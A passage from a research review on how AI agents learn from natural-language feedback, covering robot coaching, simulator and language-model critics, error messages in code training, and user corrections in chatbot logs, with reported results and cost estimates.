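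To solve this, they had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, invent the users' side of the conversation. The model received the camera images and the label for a recorded step, such as "pick up the lettuce", and wrote something a user might have said just before, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" A robot trained without these invented remarks ignored "this is not trash" and put pickles in sandwiches when it shouldn't have. With them, it followed requests and feedback much better, and chose suitable instructions over 40% more often than GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model of the time. People still had to demonstrate the tasks by remote control, and the recordings had to be divided into labelled steps of one to three seconds.

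The robot worked almost flawlessly when a human expert chose its instructions, but the researchers rejected this as a solution because relying only on people "is not scalable". In normal use, a person can interrupt the robot at any time, but may also have to signal when it should return to its earlier task. The correction affects only the current run.

*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025) removes the need for a person to put coaching into words. When the robot does something unsafe or clumsy during training, a supervisor takes over and moves it. A fixed rule adds up the movement and converts it into a short command, which the system stores with the corrected actions. This makes t very small, but the supervisor must still be present to take over. The rule also uses only changes in position, so it can't describe corrections to the robot's grip.

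Ai and colleagues reduced the work per task by collecting far more data beforehand. They coached the robot through kitchen jobs that take up to five minutes, which earlier models did very badly because they couldn't follow the coaching. A policy then learned from the coaching records to give the directions itself. On five tasks, it roughly matched a live coach, without any new demonstrations by remote control. G in the formula is now enormous, but a new task may require only someone to talk the robot through it a number of times. The robot is less reliable on unfamiliar work, succeeding 60% to 80% of the time at new tasks or tasks new to that type of robot, compared with over 90% for many tasks in its training data. The researchers also can't be sure which tasks are really new, because there is so much training data.

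Other projects do not use a human coach. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* starts its search for better wordings of the instruction from a model's narration of the robot's behaviour. The resulting policy also learns to keep the original instruction in unfamiliar situations, where changing it might do harm.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ESI*, go further and have a language model do all the coaching. It chooses each step, reviews the movements the robot's policy proposes, and accepts or corrects them. In their example, the coach tells the robot to pick up a red object and the robot reaches for a different one. The coach corrects the movement and hands back control, but the robot may then reach for the wrong object again. More coaching would fix this run, but the robot could make the same mistake in the next one.

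To prevent this, the system retrains the robot's policy after each round on the steps that worked, including successful steps from failed runs. It also revises the coach's own guidance and turns recurring operations into standard instructions. On ten tasks selected from the RoboDojo benchmark, the robot and its coach succeeded 49% of the time on average. They packed a box correctly in 10 of 20 trials, compared with reported success rates of 0% for GPT-6 Astra alone and under 3% for π0.5, an earlier robot model from Physical Intelligence.

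No person comments on the robot's behaviour in this cycle, but half of the runs still failed. Language models also don't make good coaches in every setup. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, a small model, to watch videos of failures and write the kind of corrections that had worked when people wrote them. Its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. It was at a disadvantage to the coach in *ESI*, which sees new images during the run and can direct the arm itself.

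### What people have to do only once

Much of the human work, most clearly grounding, doesn't have to be repeated. In the example above, 1,600 hours of grounding spread over 1,000 tasks come to 1.6 hours per task, and Watkins and colleagues found that grounding could save as much human effort as it took within four test environments. Developers who start from an existing language model may not have to collect any grounding data at all. But people still have to comment on each new task, and with many tasks, writing those comments takes most of the hours.

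A person doesn't always have to be present while the agent works. Annotators can comment on recordings whenever it suits them, and a project can divide the recordings among many people. This makes scheduling easier but doesn't necessarily save time, because someone still has to watch the recordings. *Yell At Your Robot* used live narration because labelling long recordings afterwards was so laborious. Late comments can help with future attempts, but they can't prevent damage during the recorded one. A person watching that paper's robot make trail mix could tell it to adjust the bag before it poured nuts onto the table.

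A trained agent may no longer need its coach, which is the best reply to the worry about autonomy. After training, Chen and colleagues' model writes better programs without receiving any feedback, and both the bag-packing robot and the kitchen robot kept much of the benefit of coaching after the coaching stopped. If a task takes 10.1 hours of comments to teach and the agent then performs it 10,000 times, the feedback takes up less than four seconds of human time per run, so reliance on people hardly limits the agent's work.

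Reliance on human feedback limits how many new tasks an agent can learn much more than how often it can perform the tasks it already knows. Ten hours of comments are worth collecting for a robot that will pack the same kind of bag every day for years, but not for a household robot that has to assemble one bookcase, because the owner could assemble it in less time. The exception is a system that uses corrections without learning from them, which may need a person again whenever its surroundings change, even for a task it has done before.

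## How well can programs and language models write the feedback instead?

A program can comment on every attempt an agent makes, so people's time no longer limits how many tasks the agent can learn. But the program needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones. In a simulator, it can look up the answer.

### Comments from a simulator

*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) presents such a program for a version of BabyAI's grid world. The program can read the mission and the true position of every object. It comments when the agent picks up the right or wrong object, and when an action has no effect, such as walking into a closed door. Each comment contains a verdict and a reason. This is scripted feedback because fixed rules determine when the program comments and templates supply the words.

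The agents learned by imitating a planner, which produced about 12,000 good runs for each task. The researchers also made a second dataset of about 4,000 good runs and 8,000 flawed ones. To make the flawed runs, they replaced some of the planner's actions with random ones and let the planner recover. An agent that imitates flawed runs would normally copy the mistakes too, but here the comments showed which actions were mistakes.

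The researchers then tested the agents on missions that differed from those in training. The table gives their success rates. The agents with feedback also learned to predict the next comment or reward.

| Training data | New combinations of colour and shape | New object locations | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs only | 16.9% | 4.9% | 33.1% |
| Good and flawed runs | 15.1% | 2.8% | 39.1% |
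| The same, with rewards | 69.4% | 21.3% | 66.2% |
| The same, with comments | 69.7% | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| The same, with both | 71.7% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

Comments made the flawed runs very useful. On new combinations of colour and shape, agents with comments succeeded about four times as often as agents without feedback, and they still succeeded far more often with a quarter of the data. But numerical rewards worked about as well. The same rules produced both, so they gave the agent nearly the same information. A program that can write accurate comments can therefore usually give equally useful rewards, and putting the feedback into words adds little. Comments did worse than rewards when objects appeared in new places, possibly because the agents had trouble with words for spatial relations.

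The agents also came to depend on the program's comments. They received comments during the tests as well as in training, and their performance collapsed when the comments stopped or random English sentences replaced them. Only agents that received both rewards and comments, and had learned to predict the comments, kept 70% to 80% of their performance.

Scripted feedback works in a simulator because the simulator has a complete record of where everything is, and a planner can work out what to do next. The agent sees only part of the environment, so it can learn from a program with fuller information. A real kitchen has no such record, and no simple rule can determine whether a contract protects a client. McCallum and colleagues expect many real settings to need human annotators or sophisticated reward models, and they expect that comments may cost more than numerical rewards.

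Some tasks outside simulators have automatic checks. A program can count the words in an essay and write "This is 40 words over the limit", but it can't detect a weak argument by counting words.

### Many ways to say the same thing

Scripted comments also tend to sound alike, and an agent trained on them may not understand feedback that is phrased differently. Xi and colleagues wrote 53 templates for four simulated environments, and GPT-4 reworded each one 70 to 200 times, producing about 5,700 sentences. For example, it reworded "Turn back." as "Make a 180-degree turn right now."

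Varying the wording of the comments raised average performance from 47.81% to 57.95%, about as large a gain as came from adding comments in a single wording.

Messenger is a game in which the agent has to deliver a message while avoiding enemies. Agents trained on template comments that only reviewed past moves, or only suggested future ones, did worse than agents trained without language. Both kinds of comment helped when the wording was varied. The agents trained on templates had probably learned to respond to particular sentences, which was of little use when the test comments were worded differently.

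GPT-4 also played the human in the tests, because recruiting people to comment live is expensive and hard to scale. It mostly reworded correct information, since at each step it received the true state of the environment and a correct hint from an expert program. It decided whether to comment, how much of the hint to use and how to phrase it.

Real people's feedback would be harder to understand than generated feedback. Xi and colleagues note that GPT-4 may miss idioms, dialects and cultural references. People also make mistakes in what they tell the agent. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' experiment, evaluators told the agent to follow a grey path it couldn't see. Training on thousands of paraphrases of a correct hint doesn't prepare an agent for such mistakes.

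Varied training gave Xi and colleagues' agents some protection against bad comments. Even with irrelevant or misleading comments at every step, they did about as well as agents trained without language. This isn't necessarily better than the collapse in *FOSSIL*, because the agents could lose everything they had gained from language and still match that baseline. McCallum and colleagues compared their agents with the same agents' normal performance.

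### A small critic trained by a large one

GPT-4 only had to reword the comments in that project, but in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (Zhong, Misra and colleagues, 2024) it had to judge which actions were good. The three test environments were ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text; ScienceWorld, where an agent carries out simple experiments; and Touchdown, where it follows directions through Google Street View.

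The policy first learned to copy demonstrations and then attempted tasks on its own. GPT-4 read up to 20 steps of an attempt at a time and listed the ones that helped. If the task was to put two candles in a drawer, putting one in counted as helpful, but closing an empty drawer didn't. The researchers used these labels to train a much smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, as a critic. The critic then identified helpful steps in new attempts, and the policy learned to copy those steps.

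| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| With added actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| With steps approved by the small critic | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| With one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6% | 49.3% | 62.8% |

The figures are shares of tasks completed. The last row is 3.5 to 12 points higher than the first, with no new demonstrations or calls to GPT-4. Most of the improvement came from practice in the test environments. Without that practice, the critic's approvals added only 1.3 to 2.2 points.

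The second row is a fairer comparison for the third, because Zhong and colleagues limited GPT-4 to 100,000 tokens of output in both cases. GPT-4 was more useful for judging actions than for choosing them. When it acted by itself, it completed only 1% to 3% of the tasks. A critic therefore doesn't have to be good at a task to give useful feedback on it, at least when it doesn't have to propose the action itself.

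The critic's output is mostly "yes" or "no", which is closer to a reward than to a comment. A second version also explained its answers and agreed with GPT-4 about as often as the first. The explanations let a person see why the critic approved a step, but the policy learned only from the approved steps.

### Human and model comments compared

Chen and colleagues compared feedback on faulty Python programs from people and from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model from 2022. Human comments helped raise the success rate of the model they were training from 26% to 36% on the first try. They also had InstructGPT write both the comments and the repairs. After training on those repairs, the model solved 19% when InstructGPT had been given one example and 25% when it had been given two, which was no better than before training and possibly worse.

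Chen and colleagues read 50 comments from each source to find out why.

| | People | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs addressed per comment | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Average length, in the full set | 69 words | 24 words |
| Comments that found nothing to fix | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated comments | 0% | 8% |

All the programs were faulty, so a comment such as "Great job!" was wrong. But weak comments can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its comments were not, and training on more of its correct repairs still didn't match the result with human feedback. Its repairs may also have differed too much from what the model being trained would write, as the benchmark's own solutions perhaps did, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the comments.

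But about half a year later, Wang and colleagues, who built the MINT test problems, had GPT-4 comment on other models' attempts as those models worked. Human evaluators found GPT-4's comments as helpful as comments written by people, and the models' performance with each supported this. Comments raised success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points across the 20 models tested. Although CodeLLaMA-34B-Instruct was among the worst at solving the problems, its comments improved the results of the stronger GPT-3.5.

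Both comparisons are out of date, since their models are several generations old. In more recent studies, how well a model does depends on the task. In 2026, Kwon and colleagues had GPT-5 mini watch videos of robot failures, and none of its corrections worked, though people's corrections often had. Donhauser and colleagues compared annotators of restaurant reviews the same year, and a fairly small model matched people on the easier labelling task and came second to the expert on the harder one. Those annotators could read the whole sentence they were labelling, but a robot's failure may come down to a few centimetres of height that are hard to judge from a video. A model that writes good comments on text may therefore still write useless ones for robots.

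### Learning from a critic's comments

Song and colleagues had a language model write all the feedback. The critic, Qwen3-235B, has 235 billion parameters, and the learner, Llama-3.1-8B, has 8 billion. The critic received a problem and the learner's attempt, with instructions to check the attempt step by step, point out mistakes and give concrete hints, in under 200 words, and to end by stating whether the attempt was correct. For the puzzles and maths, the instructions did not include the right answer.

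In one puzzle, the learner must find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. In an example from training, it started in the top left corner and had to reach a square three rows down and one column to the right. It moved right in its reasoning, decided that it could go no further, and answered "infeasible". The critic replied that the square below was open and listed the remaining squares on the way to the goal. The learner then correctly answered "right, down, down, down".

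As described earlier, training then teaches the learner to give the second answer straight away. For each revised answer y₁, the change to the policy is

(R(y₁) − b) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀),

where R(y₁) is the answer's score and b is the average score of the first attempts. The last term is the direction that makes y₁ more likely when the learner sees only the task x₀. A positive weight moves the policy in that direction and a negative weight moves it away, so the learner also gets something from revised answers that are still wrong. Training only on the correct ones, as Scheurer and colleagues had done, gave worse results in Song and colleagues' tests.

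The choice of b matters most when the critic is good. Standard methods would instead set b to the average score of the revised answers, so the learner would learn nothing from a group in which every revision succeeded. If 95% of revisions succeed and the learner writes them in groups of eight, all eight will be correct in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups would be wasted.

The method has a mathematical flaw, which Song and colleagues accept on purpose. The learner wrote y₁ after reading the comment, but training treats y₁ as an answer to the task alone. An exact correction would multiply each weight by

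π(y₁ | x₀) ÷ π(y₁ | x₁),

where x₁ is the task plus the first attempt and the comment. This ratio can become extreme over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less likely without the comment, the ratio is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If each is 5% more likely, the ratio is about 130. A handful of answers would then dominate the training. Song and colleagues leave out the correction, which introduces some bias but made training more stable and gave better final results.

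Their second method trains the learner to predict the critic's comment, word by word, from the task and its own attempt. Song and colleagues argue that this helps the learner solve problems because rewards contain little information while success is rare. If a learner succeeds in a fraction ε of its attempts, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to work out reliably which way to change. Before training, their learner solved only about 0.1% of one kind of matrix puzzle, but it received a comment after every failure. Their proof covers only a simplified learner early in training, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for a full language model.

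They compared both methods with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The model normally learns only from the scores. In a two-round version, it also reads comments and revises its answers, but it isn't specifically trained to answer without comments. The table shows the quality of the trained models' first attempts, made without comments.

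| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two rounds | Learning from revised answers | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who lies | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Matrix puzzle | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (harder maths) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
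| Short stories, scored from 1 to 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On two of the three puzzles, both methods more than doubled GRPO's success rate. Song and colleagues observed that GRPO could get stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid in the path puzzle, whereas a comment could show the learner that a path existed. The gains in maths were much smaller. On MATH500, the two methods beat GRPO by 2.2 and 4.1 points, or by 4.0 and 7.8 points with a different set of training problems. Song and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems, as they do in the puzzles.

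Most of the benefit came from the comments' content, not from having another try. When Song and colleagues replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from revised answers worked clearly less well. After training to predict the comments, the learner could also write comments on its own work. Using these to revise its answers improved them further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

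These results don't show that feedback is better than demonstrations. In the path example, the critic's comment contained the entire solution, and the learner only had to turn a list of squares into directions. The critic was also about 29 times the size of the learner, and GRPO used no such critic. Some of the improvement may come from a large model teaching a small one, which wouldn't help a developer who already has the strongest model available. The CodeLLaMA result suggests that critics can sometimes help stronger models, but Song and colleagues' main experiments don't test this.

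### Learning from other attempts

GRPO already produces a group of answers to every problem, and the wrong ones often fail in different places. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses these answers as an extra source of feedback. Its system, GOLF, collects all the failed attempts at a problem and the comments on them, then has the model use them to write new answers. If one attempt sets up an equation correctly and another solves it correctly, for example, the model can combine the two.

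GOLF adds a successful new answer to the training group only when the original attempts did badly. Suppose a model fails all eight attempts at a problem. Every score equals the average of 0, so GRPO gets no training signal. If one of the new answers is correct, GOLF replaces one of the failures with it. The average is now 1/8, so the correct answer counts for 0.875 and each remaining failure for −0.125. Adding new answers to every group worked much less well, probably because most of those groups already provided a training signal.

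The model also earns reward for the quality of its revisions, so it learns to use feedback while it learns the task. This form of grounding needs no separate dataset. On a test of using checklists to improve answers, a Llama model trained with GOLF met every requirement 57% of the time, compared with 43% after ordinary GRPO. GRPO made the model slightly worse at revising answers about law.

In maths, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.5% on AIME 2024 with GOLF, compared with 55.0% with GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points. On tests of following precise instructions, the gains were 2 to 4 points. On open-ended requests such as chat and creative writing, the Llama model averaged 50.2 with GOLF, compared with 40.9 with *Critique-GRPO*, which uses comments but not the other attempts. With Qwen, the difference was only 2.3 points.

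Huang and colleagues also removed each source of feedback in turn:

| Removed | Open-ended requests | Maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other attempts | −12.2% | −6.6% | −2.0% |
| Comments | −18.9% | −4.9% | −3.6% |

In maths, the other attempts mattered slightly more than the comments. The model writes these attempts anyway, so collecting them adds no cost. Part of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore doesn't require a critic.

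The critic that wrote the maths comments was given the correct answers. For precise instructions, Huang and colleagues converted the output of checking programs into sentences, so this feedback was still scripted. Someone had to supply the answers and write the checks. In the open-ended tests, one language model wrote the comments and decided the rewards, and another graded the results. The high scores therefore show that language models rate GOLF's answers highly, but not necessarily that people would.

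Huang and colleagues report that GOLF reached the same level in 2.2 times fewer training steps on open-ended requests. But each step takes more computation, because the model writes a second group of answers and a critic writes comments. GOLF therefore reduces computation by less than it reduces steps, and may not reduce it at all.

### When the critic is wrong

Critics' error rates vary widely. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the steps that GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from 2023, had marked as helpful.

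| Test | GPT-4, correct approvals | Llama 2, correct approvals |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22 of 22 | 18 of 56 |
| ScienceWorld | 38 of 49 | 38 of 79 |
| Touchdown | 22 of 27 | 24 of 62 |

Llama 2 was wrong more often than right. It approved of opening cupboards unrelated to the task, and going to the bedroom when the instructions said the object was in the workshop. The check covered only ten stretches of play per test for each model and didn't count helpful steps that a critic missed.

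Training on bad feedback sometimes made the policy worse than using no feedback. After training on Llama 2's verdicts, the policy completed 56.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.6% after only copying demonstrations. It also got slightly worse at Touchdown and slightly better at ScienceWorld. The policy had no other information about which steps were good, so it copied useless steps along with the good ones.

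An independent test of the results gives a system much more protection. If a critic tells a learner to fix the wrong line of a program, the revised program will probably fail its tests. Chen and colleagues' method would throw that program away, and Song and colleagues' method of learning from revised answers would make the learner less likely to produce it. The bad comment would waste some computing but teach the learner little that was false. The same applies to maths problems with known answers, but not to Song and colleagues' other method, in which the learner practises predicting the comments themselves, including any mistakes. The reward for correct answers works against learning those mistakes, though.

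For essays or advice, the score often comes from another language model or from the critic itself. A critic biased toward confident language may recommend more of it and then score the revised answer higher for including it. Huang and colleagues warn that training can reinforce a model judge's biases in this way. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisy or subjective enough to need filtering.

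Feedback from language models is therefore safest where a program can check the final answer. The feedback is still useful there, because a failed test shows that code is wrong but not how to fix it. Model feedback is hardest to trust in the fields where people's comments cost the most, such as law, because programs can't easily check the answers.

### What a model's comment costs

Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's comments on one model's attempts at all the MINT problems cost about $100, or 7% of what people would have charged. Each comment cost roughly 6 cents, compared with 90 cents for a person's. GPT-4 read about 3 million tokens at 3 cents per thousand and wrote about 100,000 at 6 cents per thousand, so reading cost about $90 and writing only $6. Long attempts are therefore expensive to comment on, for models as well as people.

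At MINT's 2023 price of 6 cents each, 100,000 comments would cost about $6,000, compared with about $152,000 at the $1.52 per human comment worked out earlier. The cost now depends heavily on the model. In Donhauser and colleagues' 2026 study, using GPT-5.2 Pro instead of a small open model would have removed much of the saving over crowdworkers. The prices in that study are for labels, and a written comment would usually require more output.

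Reinforcement learning can also use far more comments than any human project would collect. Feedback for a run with a million attempts would cost about $60,000 at the MINT price. Zhong and colleagues' small critic is one way to reduce this cost. The 100,000 tokens that GPT-4 wrote to train it would have cost about $6 at the same price, although having GPT-4 read the attempts would probably have cost more. After that, the critic could judge new attempts on a single graphics processor.

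Scripted comments are even cheaper once the rules exist, because a program can produce millions of them for almost nothing. The main expense is building the simulator, the planner and the templates, and a developer who moves to a new environment may have to build them all again. A developer can get a language model to comment on a new kind of text by changing its instructions, so a language model is cheaper for a project with many different tasks and few attempts at each.

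## Can agents learn from feedback that arises in ordinary use?

Some feedback arises without anyone paying people or running a model to write it. A faulty program may produce an error message when it runs, and a user may reply "no, I meant the other file" after a chatbot edits the wrong document. Song and colleagues note that both kinds of feedback are already plentiful. A coding agent can often also read error messages while it works, because it can run its program and try again. A user's correction comes only after a bad answer, so it helps the next user only if the agent learns from it.

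### From an error message to an update

Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. It writes one line that divides the sum of the list by its length. This works until a test supplies an empty list. The program then stops and prints "ZeroDivisionError", with the line number and the input that caused the crash. After reading this, the model can correct the function so that it returns 0 for an empty list.

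A developer could train the model on the corrected program, as Chen and colleagues did with repairs based on people's comments. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out the rewriting. Their model rereads its original program with the error message in view, and the system compares its predictions with those it made before. Each possible next word or symbol gets the value

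log [π(word | task, feedback, program so far) ÷ π(word | task, program so far)].

In the example, the function's only line begins with "return". Suppose the model gives this word a probability of 0.90 without the error message and 0.30 with it. The word's value is then ln(0.30 ÷ 0.90), or about −1.1. The probability of "if", which would begin a check for an empty list, rises from 0.05 to 0.65, so "if" gets a value of about +2.6. Training makes "return" less likely at that point and "if" more likely, even when the prompt contains only the task. Words that the error message doesn't affect have values near zero. In ordinary pass-or-fail training, every word of the failed program would get the same value.

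### Error messages compared with pass or fail

Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 131 recent programming contest problems. The share it solved rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which learned only from passes and failures. Their method reached GRPO's final level with a quarter as many attempts. Training on the model's own successful corrections reached 42.7% and required twice as many generated programs. The final evaluation used the same problems as training, with half of the tests hidden during training, so these results may not carry over fully to new problems.

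The error messages were not the only feedback. When the model had solved a problem in another attempt, it also saw that solution while rereading the failed one. The researchers tested the two separately:

| What the model saw when rereading | Problems solved after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 39.9% |
| Its own correct solution, if it had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

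Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although GRPO's 41.2% comes from a slightly longer run. They helped much more when combined with a correct solution, but on very hard problems there is no correct solution to show. Another experiment used problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When trained on one such problem at a time, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts as it needed by simply trying again. With pass-or-fail training, the model can't begin to learn until its first success.

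The method depends on the model's ability to work out its mistake from the message. The smallest Qwen3 model gained little over GRPO, and an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than it did with GRPO.

A simpler idea is to reward a model for the share of tests its program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that this doesn't reliably work better than rewarding only programs that pass every test. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may use an approach that can never pass the tenth, so training the model to write more programs like it doesn't necessarily bring the model closer to a correct one. A more detailed score is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation of what is wrong with the program.

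Text feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied a similar method to KernelBench, where the feedback included how fast a program ran as well as whether it was correct. Models trained with this feedback scored 26.3% on average, and models trained without it scored 30.4%. Results varied widely between the three runs, but the models trained with feedback scored lower in each. The paper's explanation is that a detailed score such as running speed may already contain most of what the text would add.

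Longer tasks produce text at every step. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the output after each action and judge whether the action had helped. Adding these judgements to the reward for the final result raised the score of an agent that used tools to solve maths problems from 0.19 to 0.25. For an agent that operated a computer through its screen, the score rose only from 0.31 to 0.33. The tasks produced the output anyway, but running the judge took extra computing.

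### What error messages leave out

Collecting error messages adds almost no cost because pass-or-fail training already runs the programs. Hübotter and colleagues' method adds only the rereading, which is much faster than writing a new program. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes running the code as a relatively cheap and faithful source of feedback where tests exist. Somebody has to write those tests, but developers have already done so for much existing software.

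In the example, the message shows where the program crashed but not what the average of an empty list should be. Returning 0 stops the crash, but if the numbers are exam marks, a student who hasn't taken any exams would get an average of zero. Only a test that contains the intended answer, or a person who knows what the program is for, can show that this is wrong. Other mistakes, such as editing the wrong file without crashing, produce no error message.

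### How often users correct an agent

Users know what they meant, so an agent can ask them for corrections. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early chatbot that learned this way. It estimated from each reply whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, it learned to imitate their message. Otherwise it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer.

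The chatbot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. After training on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 120,000 examples from its own conversations raised this to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000 examples of people talking to each other, the gain was only 1.6 points. Training on 20,000 answers to its question helped about as much as training on 60,000 ordinary messages. But its accuracy fell when it learned from its own replies, even those that seemed to have satisfied users. The users were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary people would answer the question.

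Later researchers looked for feedback that people give without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took 300 conversations from a public collection of a million, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users most often repeated or rephrased their request (37 cases) or asked for something missing from the answer (24). In 13 cases they said only that the answer was wrong, and in 9 they praised it. Only 18 cases included some information about the error or how to fix it, such as "no, I meant the other file".

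All these conversations had more than one exchange, which was true of only about 334,000 of the million. The whole collection would therefore contain roughly

18 ÷ 223 × 334,000 ≈ 27,000

informative corrections, or fewer than three per hundred conversations. With only 18 cases to go on, this is a rough estimate. At the $1.52 per comment worked out earlier, 27,000 comments would cost about $41,000, and a popular chatbot has far more than a million conversations.

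Other estimates of how often users give feedback differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search about 149,000 longer conversations from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs. GPT-4 found satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Its figure is higher partly because it counted any rephrased request or call for clarification as feedback.

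Researchers usually detect feedback by giving a language model a list of feedback types and asking it to find examples. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were real feedback, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Many of the false alarms were follow-up questions that might or might not imply a complaint. The same search on the full collection returned 173,859 examples, of which perhaps 75,000 are real if the error rate was the same. Current models would probably do better, but some cases are unclear even to people.

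Silence is even harder to interpret. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model labels its own past conversations without annotators. Its instructions suggest that a user moving on to the next stage is often a good sign. That makes sense when the user needs a correct result before continuing, but a chatbot user may move on because they have given up.

Real feedback is also less useful than the feedback in many experiments. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model assess whether feedback was relevant, identified the problem, was specific and could be acted on. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but in 50.4% with real users, even though the real-user data came from conversations that others had selected for the feedback they contained.

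### What training on replies gained

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the error message with the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words in its answer, and training discourages them. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly change, so training on the message has almost no effect.

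Researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing user feedback, and another copy on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
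| Hard maths and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but nobody had to write anything specifically for training. Selecting which conversations to train on clearly helped, whereas training on random ones made the model slightly worse at maths and programming. The results also depend on the model. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 points on maths and programming.

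Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported much larger gains, but for models that had not yet been trained to chat. After they trained the largest model on about 8,400 replies that users had liked, GPT-4 rated that model's answers above those of the same model before training 78% of the time. With random replies, the figure was 75%, so most of the improvement came from training on chatbot conversations, whether or not users had liked the replies.

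Learning one person's preferences may be easier. With users simulated by a language model, Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL needed about 10 sessions on average to adapt to a user. It needed 14 when it learned only from whether each reply had satisfied the user, and 30 when it learned only from corrections, which were more informative but rarer. It would probably need more sessions with real people, whose feedback is much less clear.

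### When replies make a model worse

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to replace ones that users had complained about. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers.

Vicuna and Mistral were trained on answers that GPT-4o-mini generated in response to WildChat complaints. On a test of short questions, Vicuna scored 6.86 when GPT-4o-mini had been given the complaints and 6.38 when it had not. On longer, harder requests, Vicuna scored lower with the complaints (23.4) than without them (28.0) or before training (26.0). Mistral also scored lower on the harder requests with the complaints (31.8) than without them (51.7).

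A likely reason is that many complaints contain wishes that the original request didn't mention. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, gets one with walnuts and replies that they are allergic to nuts. A model trained to answer the original request with a nut-free recipe learns to leave out nuts for everyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which harms its responses to requests that are already clear and complete.

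Li and colleagues try to prevent this by dividing each user reply into parts. A correction of a factual error applies to anyone who makes the same request, so the model learns it as a default. A request for a kitchen analogy is optional, and a second component learns when such a refinement would suit an answer. The model learns nothing from an unrelated request, such as one for a poem. In the real conversations, only about 19% of the parts were necessary corrections, while 43% were optional and 38% gave no usable direction.

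Training on feedback sorted in this way raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 3.8 points on precise instructions and 2.5 on general requests. When the model was also taught the optional wishes as defaults, it scored 2.1 points lower on precise instructions than with the full method.

### Who replies, and who has agreed to it

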